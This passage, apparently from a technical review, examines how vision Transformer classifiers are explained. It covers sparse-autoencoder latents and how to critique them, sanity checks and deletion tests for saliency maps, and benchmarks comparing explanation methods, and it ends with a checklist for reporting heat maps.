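| Selected latents | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Selected latents account for the score far better than selected neurons. However, a circuit may also contain error terms for whatever the SAE did not reconstruct. An error term can improve the result without explaining anything, and the study's circuit for detecting the left side of an object contains one. The method also averages each latent over all tokens and summarises attention only through gradients, so it can't show which patch passed information to which.

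Removing latents gave more direct evidence. The classifier associated freight cars with graffiti, and the circuit for one image contained a latent for graffiti. The researchers removed this latent, along with latents for shortcuts in six other classes. This improved how well the class score separated real members of a class from images that contained only the shortcut, from 0.854 to 0.904 on a measure where 1 is perfect separation. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. An existing method that analyses all the training images of a class reached 0.917 on the separation measure.

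### Directions that need no training

Some directions already have a meaning in the model. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) multiply intermediate token vectors by the classifier's weights for each class. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting all the matrices to match would rotate these weights too, so the products would stay the same.

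In ViT-B/32, the correct class ranked first for 61% of the final patch tokens. With attention between patch tokens removed, this fell to 0.12%, so the class information in a token depends almost entirely on context. The correct class ranked first for 72% of tokens on the object and 56% of tokens outside it. A late SAE latent for "dog" may therefore be active on a patch of grass. Class directions require no extra network, but they can't reveal features that aren't classes, such as fur or graffiti.

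### Criticisms of SAE latents

One objection is that the list of latents depends on how one trains the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports this problem, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) argues that there is no single correct set of latents to find. Gorton's double-curve detector is a small example, since its strength depended on the penalty. This undermines any claim that a model has exactly the features an SAE finds.

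Variation between SAEs is less of a problem for claims about interventions. Removing the graffiti latent reduced the classifier's reliance on graffiti, and that remains true even if another SAE would have divided the same information differently. To check whether a latent is stable, one can train a second SAE from another random seed and look for a latent that has nearly the same direction and is activated most strongly by the same patches.

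Training an SAE to use few latents at a time causes another problem, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named absorption in 2024. Suppose an SAE has one latent for round fruit and one for Granny Smith apples. A picture of a Granny Smith should activate both. If training adds the round-fruit direction to the Granny Smith latent, the SAE can reconstruct the same vector with that latent alone. The round-fruit latent then stays off for Granny Smiths, although the model still represents them as round. An inactive latent is therefore poor evidence that a feature is absent. One can check for absorption by testing the latent on varied examples of its supposed concept, not only those that activate it.

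*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines how an SAE's design relates to the arrangement of concepts it can detect. A TopK SAE, for instance, allows as many active latents for a patch of plain sky as for a face, though the face probably involves more features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* acknowledges such limitations and predicts that newer SAE designs will improve the latents. Those designs may help with absorption or a fixed $k$, but they would still impose some assumption about how features are arranged.

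*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) raises a more practical doubt, using the detection of known concepts as a test case. Someone who already suspects that graffiti is a shortcut can collect images with and without it, subtract the average activations and use the difference as a direction. This takes minutes, whereas an SAE takes hours and may divide graffiti among several latents. The freight-car experiment doesn't include this simpler method. The strongest reply is that an SAE can suggest a shortcut nobody had thought to look for. But the seven classes in that experiment came from an earlier list of known shortcuts, so it tested only whether latents can locate and remove a shortcut that had already been found.

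## Testing whether a transferred explanation is right

Researchers can test a claim about a direction by changing the direction and measuring the effect. A heat map is harder to test because it can look sensible even when it depends little on the model. Each of the four usual tests detects only some kinds of error.

### Randomising the weights

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, block by block from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

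Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a relative of the deconvnet that discards negative signals at every ReLU, gave almost the same map even when all of Inception v3's weights were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. A bird was still visible in the maps after they randomised several blocks, because both methods multiply by the image. On a handwritten digit with a black background, for example, the product is zero outside the digit whatever the gradient is. But the signs of the scores became random almost immediately. If one map has scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and another has 4, −3, −2 and 1, their rank correlation is 1 without the signs and 0.2 with them.

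Adebayo and colleagues tested convolutional and fully connected networks. On a Transformer, the architecture determines some of the results in advance. Attention rollout doesn't use the classifier, so randomising the classifier leaves its map unchanged. Grad-CAM at its usual target uses activations computed before the last block's attention, so randomising everything above that point changes only the channel weights. Those activations may still contain the outline of an object.

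*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the block-by-block test to HiT, a Transformer designed for patch-level interpretability. The maps changed greatly, which the paper treats as evidence that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can't show this, because a program that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would also pass by producing a new map each time the weights changed.

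*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that noise helps a method pass a randomisation check, and that a good map may rightly stay partly the same. Randomising the top layers of VGG-16 doesn't change the activations below them, and some of those activations remain influential whatever the new weights are. Relevance propagation, which produces little noise, therefore keeps part of its original map. The effect may be stronger in Transformers, because the residual stream carries activations past the randomised layers.

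The test's result also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passes the test on these images.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) includes pretrained ViTs in a different version of the randomisation test, which randomises ten randomly chosen layers. It scores a method by one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps, so a map whose signs all flipped would count as unchanged. A second check shuffles the image's pixels, and a method passes if its map changes, so even an edge detector would pass. Both checks used 32 images and one seed.

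### Deleting and restoring the top-ranked parts

A deletion test, like the top-$k$ test on ViT-S, removes the highest-ranked parts of the image first, usually in steps of 10%, and records how quickly the class score falls. An insertion test adds them to a blank or blurred image in the same order. With a good map, the score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

The insertion and deletion tests can give conflicting results for the same map. If the model can recognise a dog from either eye, a map that ranks one eye first and the other fiftieth scores well on insertion, because adding one eye restores the prediction. It scores badly on deletion, because the second eye preserves the prediction until step fifty. Reporting both scores shows whether the map gives high ranks to all the evidence for the prediction or only to enough of it to restore the prediction.

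Both tests are also subject to missingness bias, and they can favour a method that uses the same mask. Suppose losing the content of region A lowers the log-odds by 2, and losing that of region B lowers them by 0.5. A black square over B also happens to resemble another class, which lowers them by a further 2. Occlusion with black squares then ranks B first, while token deletion ranks A first. A deletion test with black squares scores the occlusion ranking higher, by 2.5 to 2, although B's content hardly matters. A test that deletes tokens scores the token-deletion ranking higher, by 2 to 0.5. A fair comparison needs at least one removal method that none of the competing explanations used.

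In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) examined four common deletion measures on ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B. They compared ten explanation methods with random scores, replacing removed pixels with the image's average colour. The random scores did about as well as some of the methods and better than a few. Integrated gradients ranked best on the three measures that remove the most relevant pixels first, and worst on the one that removes the least relevant first.

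In one photograph of a linnet, removing the 30% of pixels with the highest scores lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 for all three maps tested, including the random one. This seems to conflict with earlier work by Naseer and colleagues, who found that ViTs can often classify an image with half its patches blacked out. The shape of the mask probably explains the difference. The random map scores each pixel independently, so removing 30% of pixels takes about 77 of the 256 in every patch and damages every token, whereas removing 30% of the patches leaves the other 70% intact. Some of the random map's success may therefore come from its finely scattered mask, and a fairer baseline would shuffle scores in pieces as large as those of the method under test.

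Wu and colleagues propose a measure called SaCo, which removes groups of pixels one at a time instead of cumulatively. It sorts the pixels into $K$ equal groups by score, with total scores $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge s_K$, and measures the confidence drop $d_i$ from replacing each group alone. Then

$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}|s_i-s_j|},$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is 1 if $d_i\ge d_j$ and −1 otherwise. Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1 and cause drops of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. Two pairs are in the right order and add 3 and 5, while the last pair is in the wrong order and subtracts 2. The result is 6/10 = 0.6. Random scores average zero.

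The table gives averages over the three models on ImageNet.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention times its gradient, all layers (Chefer, Gur and Wolf) | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Relevance times attention gradient (Chefer, Gur and Wolf) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Last layer's attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
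| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| CP-LRP | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

Adding gradients helped most. With ten groups, adding them raised the score of the last layer's attention from 0.18 to 0.38, while combining all layers without gradients raised it only to 0.25. This is good evidence that attention weights alone leave out something important about the prediction.

The ranking of the other methods is less certain. Attention scores whole patches, so its groups form connected areas, while integrated gradients scores single pixels and can produce scattered groups that all do similar damage when removed. Grad-CAM also scores patches and still did poorly, so this difference can't be the only reason for the ranking. CP-LRP's result contrasts with its strong result in the tests by Achtibat and colleagues, who found that it needs the $\gamma$-rule on ViTs. Wu and colleagues may have used the basic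 rule. Removing one group at a time also has the same weakness as leave-one-out. If two groups contain the same evidence, SaCo penalises a map that rightly scores both highly.

### Comparing with a known cause

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a dataset of computer-generated birds that lets researchers remove a part of a bird without masking anything. Each bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail, and the dataset defines 50 species as combinations of these parts. To remove a beak, the researchers render the scene again without it. They also trained the networks on birds with missing parts, counting every species that fits the remaining parts as correct, so the networks had seen such images in training.

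One test ranks the parts by the sum of the map's scores within each, then compares this ranking with how much the model's score drops when each part is missing. Other tests keep only the parts that the map marks as important, or remove them, and check whether the prediction stays the same. A further test generates maps for two different species and checks whether each map highlights the parts that belong to that species. Attention rollout cannot pass this test because it ignores the class.

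Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and methods, including VGG16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The methods ranked differently on different networks. Gradient times input and Grad-CAM seemed to work better on the convolutional networks, while the relevance method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf on the ViT had the second-highest overall score of any combination. Methods that run on any network consistently scored higher on VGG16 than on ResNet-50, so the difference is not simply between convolution and attention. Every method was weak at ranking the parts by importance, even when it found the right ones.

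The parts are small, which puts coarse maps at a disadvantage. The ranking test also assumes that each part contributes separately. With only 50 species drawn from 2,592 possible combinations, a few parts are often enough to identify a species, so the effect of removing a single part may understate its importance. Hesse and colleagues allow for alternative sets of parts in one of the other tests.

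Good results on these birds show that a method can recover a known cause in a network trained this way, but a ViT trained on photographs may combine evidence differently. A test closer to the method's intended use is to fine-tune a copy of the actual model on images in which a small added mark determines the label, check that the model relies on the mark, and see whether the map highlights it. Passing this test still doesn't prove that the method would find a less obvious cause.

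### Changing the image slightly

If faint noise in an image changes the explanation map but not the prediction, interpreting the map's details is risky. Sensitivity tests add such noise to a few copies of the image and measure how much the map changes. Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek ran this test on a ViT that classifies chest X-rays in *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* (2023). The average change was 0.21 for LIME, 0.07 for attention rollout and 0.06 for the relevance method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf.

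A map can be stable because it contains almost no information, as a blank map would be. For the result above, Komorowski and colleagues took the maximum attention over heads. When they used the average instead, the change was only 0.06, but the map highlighted nearly the whole X-ray. Instability can also come from the model rather than the explanation method, since noise can shift the model from one piece of evidence to another that supports the same prediction.

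### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The most direct test of whether explanation methods transfer is the August 2026 preprint by Nishankar and colleagues, which also contains the Grad-CAM comparison described earlier. They ran 13 methods across ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and six newer designs that use attention, and report results for 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. Each explanation map is for the class the network predicted. Attention rollout and AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16, because rollout needs a class token and the AttnLRP software had no rules for the other kinds of attention.

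The table shows all the methods except Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Where a cell has two values, the first is for ResNet-50 and the second is for ViT-B/16. Lower sensitivity is better. Times are averaged over the networks on which each method ran.

| Method | Peak in box | Share on object | Sensitivity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.44 / 0.30 | 0.77 / 2.69 | 0.03 |
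| Gradient times input | 0.86 / 0.64 | 0.44 / 0.31 | 0.91 / 3.29 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 / 0.64 | – | 0.89 / 1.11 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.40 | 0.24 / 0.70 | 0.02 |
| VarGrad (variance of noisy gradients) | 0.98 / 0.76 | 0.58 / 0.40 | 0.61 / 16.41 | 0.04 |
| GradientSHAP (gradients from random baselines) | 0.92 / 0.70 | – | 0.96 / 1.42 | 0.03 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 / 0.76 | – | 0.94 / 1.00 | 11.01 |
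| RISE | 0.82 / 0.73 | – | 0.33 / 0.19 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.94 / 0.87 | – | 1.31 / 1.68 | 1.49 |
| Attention rollout | – / 0.64 | – | – / 0.09 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | – / 0.83 | – | – / 0.93 | 0.06 |

Every method that ran on both networks placed its peak in the box less often on ViT-B/16, and all except RISE became less stable. Rollout had the most stable maps, but they were nearly flat and located the object barely better than chance.

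Random points score as high as 0.61 on the box test because a box covers 59% of the image on average. The objects cover less than a third of the box area, so a peak inside the box may still miss the object.

Grad-CAM's three perfect box scores fall to between 0.51 and 0.60 against the exact outlines, partly because the outline is a stricter target and partly because the outline test measures how much of the whole map's value falls inside the object, while the box test checks only the position of the peak. A blurred map centred on a small object can have its peak in the right place and half its value outside the outline. On the outline test, VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks, which undermines the impression from the box test that Grad-CAM locates objects best.

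Nishankar and colleagues measured transfer by ranking the methods on each network by their box scores and correlating the rankings for every pair of networks. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect transfer, and unrelated rankings would give about 0. The average correlation was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation between ResNet-50 and the linear-attention model EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17.

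Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ account for much of that mismatch. Without them, the correlation recalculated from the published scores rises from 0.17 to about 0.87 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, and from about 0.48 to 0.65 between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. For these pairs, the order of the remaining methods transfers fairly well, even though their scores on ViT-B/16 are lower.

### Why the faithfulness score found nothing

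The correlation of 0.35 concerns where maps peak, not whether they are faithful. To measure faithfulness, Nishankar and colleagues changed random sets of pixels and correlated each set's attribution with the change in the model's output. A statistical test found no consistent difference between the methods on this measure (p = 0.57), whereas the box and sensitivity scores did distinguish them.

This result is unsurprising given the settings. Each set contained 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent, and changing so few scattered pixels should barely affect the output. Each image also had only 20 sets. A correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers is typically about 0.23 away from zero, and Nishankar and colleagues report a spread of 0.22 to 0.25 across images. The measure therefore returned little more than noise, so the result is not evidence that the methods are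 equally faithful.

Komorowski and colleagues used the same kind of measure and report averages of 0.07 for LIME, 0.10 for attention and 0.16 for the relevance method. They took absolute values for attention because its maps don't depend on the class. If they did so image by image, pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.13 would produce absolute values with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08, matching the reported figures. The attention figure is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. The relevance method's average over 300 images is clearly above zero, but the standard deviation of 0.18 makes it a poor guide to any single X-ray.

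Nishankar and colleagues used a second faithfulness measure, which masks pixels in larger steps. On ViT-B/16, RISE (0.089) and occlusion (0.079) scored highest. Both methods also mask pixels, so the measure may give higher scores to explanations that use its own kind of mask. However, LIME masks pixels too, and it scored −0.051. Over all eight networks, the differences between methods were not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

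### How far the benchmark can be trusted

The occlusion method in the benchmark slides a grey or zero-valued mask over the pixels and does not remove tokens. The fall in its box score from 0.95 to 0.76 therefore applies only to the convolutional version of the method run on a ViT, not to token deletion. Occlusion also need not take 11 seconds. Its runtime depends on the window and stride, which the preprint doesn't report, and on how many masked images are processed at once. RISE normally uses thousands of masks and took 0.67 seconds, while a patch-aligned occlusion map needs only 197 passes. Some of the other timings are also odd. For example, SmoothGrad averages many gradients but took less time than saliency, which needs only one.

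Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every map before scoring it. If the grass counts against "dog" by 0.5 and the dog's head counts in favour by 0.4, this moves the peak from the head to the grass. Taking absolute values therefore penalises methods that report evidence against a class, such as integrated gradients and AttnLRP. It also discards the signs, which were informative in the randomisation tests.

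The networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the design can't separate the effects of architecture and size, as Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge. They used a single random seed. They also judged the maps mainly by location, although a faithful map should highlight the background whenever the model relies on it.

Some of the published results may also rest on only about 50 images. For PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and the two EfficientViTs, 43 of the 44 box scores are multiples of 0.02. A sample of 50 images would produce this pattern, since each image would be worth 0.02, but a sample of 1,000 almost never would. The averages of the first faithfulness measure range from −0.072 to 0.085, which is also about the scatter expected from 50 images. If some results do rest on so few images, differences of less than 0.1 between box scores mean little.

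### Evidence that Transformers do better

A study of seven methods reached the opposite conclusion about Transformers. *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) measured consistency and sensitivity. Consistency is how similar a map stays, after undoing any flip or rotation, when a change such as a flip or a shift in brightness leaves the prediction the same. Sensitivity is how much the map changes when the prediction does, either because of the image or because an earlier training checkpoint replaces the final model. Higher is better for both, and the COSE score is their harmonic mean, so a blank map scores badly.

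They used supervised and self-supervised versions of four architectures. These are averages of the published scores over five datasets, in percent.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.9 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 54.3 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 53.7 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 61.3 |
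| LIME | 58.0 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 61.1 |

Daroya and colleagues found that Transformers scored higher on average than convolutional networks with every method, and suggest that this is because Transformers have a global view of the image. But much of the gap comes from ResNet-50's low scores. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, scores close to the two Transformers with most methods and higher than both with Grad-CAM++ on all five datasets. Training and other design choices could therefore matter as much as attention.

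COSE doesn't test whether the highlighted region influenced the prediction. A program that outlined the main object and filled it with a different texture for each predicted class could score well using only the model's predicted class. The sensitivity requirement can also be wrong. If a model distinguishes two bird species by their beaks, a correct map should highlight the beak for both. This may contribute to the low scores on the dataset of bird species, though Daroya and colleagues attribute them to Grad-CAM's large highlighted areas.

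COSE and the 2026 benchmark can both be right, because they measure different properties. A ViT's maps may follow ordinary changes to a photograph well and still change a lot when noise is added, or peak outside the object. Neither study settles whether the maps are more faithful on one architecture than on the other.

### A checklist for reporting a heat map

1. Name the model checkpoint, the software version, the layer and tensor, and the exact score explained. State how the program handled heads, extra tokens and negative values.
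2. Choose the images before looking at their maps, and give each map's largest value before rescaling.
3. Randomise the classifier and then the blocks below it. Compare the maps with their signs intact.
4. Run deletion and insertion with two ways of removing content, including token deletion if the model allows it. Compare the results with random scores in pieces of the same size.
5. Test the method on a copy of the model with a planted cause.
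6. Add slight noise to the image, and report the change in the class score alongside the change in the map.
7. Give the number of images and seeds, and the spread between images as well as the average.
8. Match the claim to the test. "The map peaks on the dog" needs only an outline of the dog, but "the model used the dog" needs an intervention on the dog.
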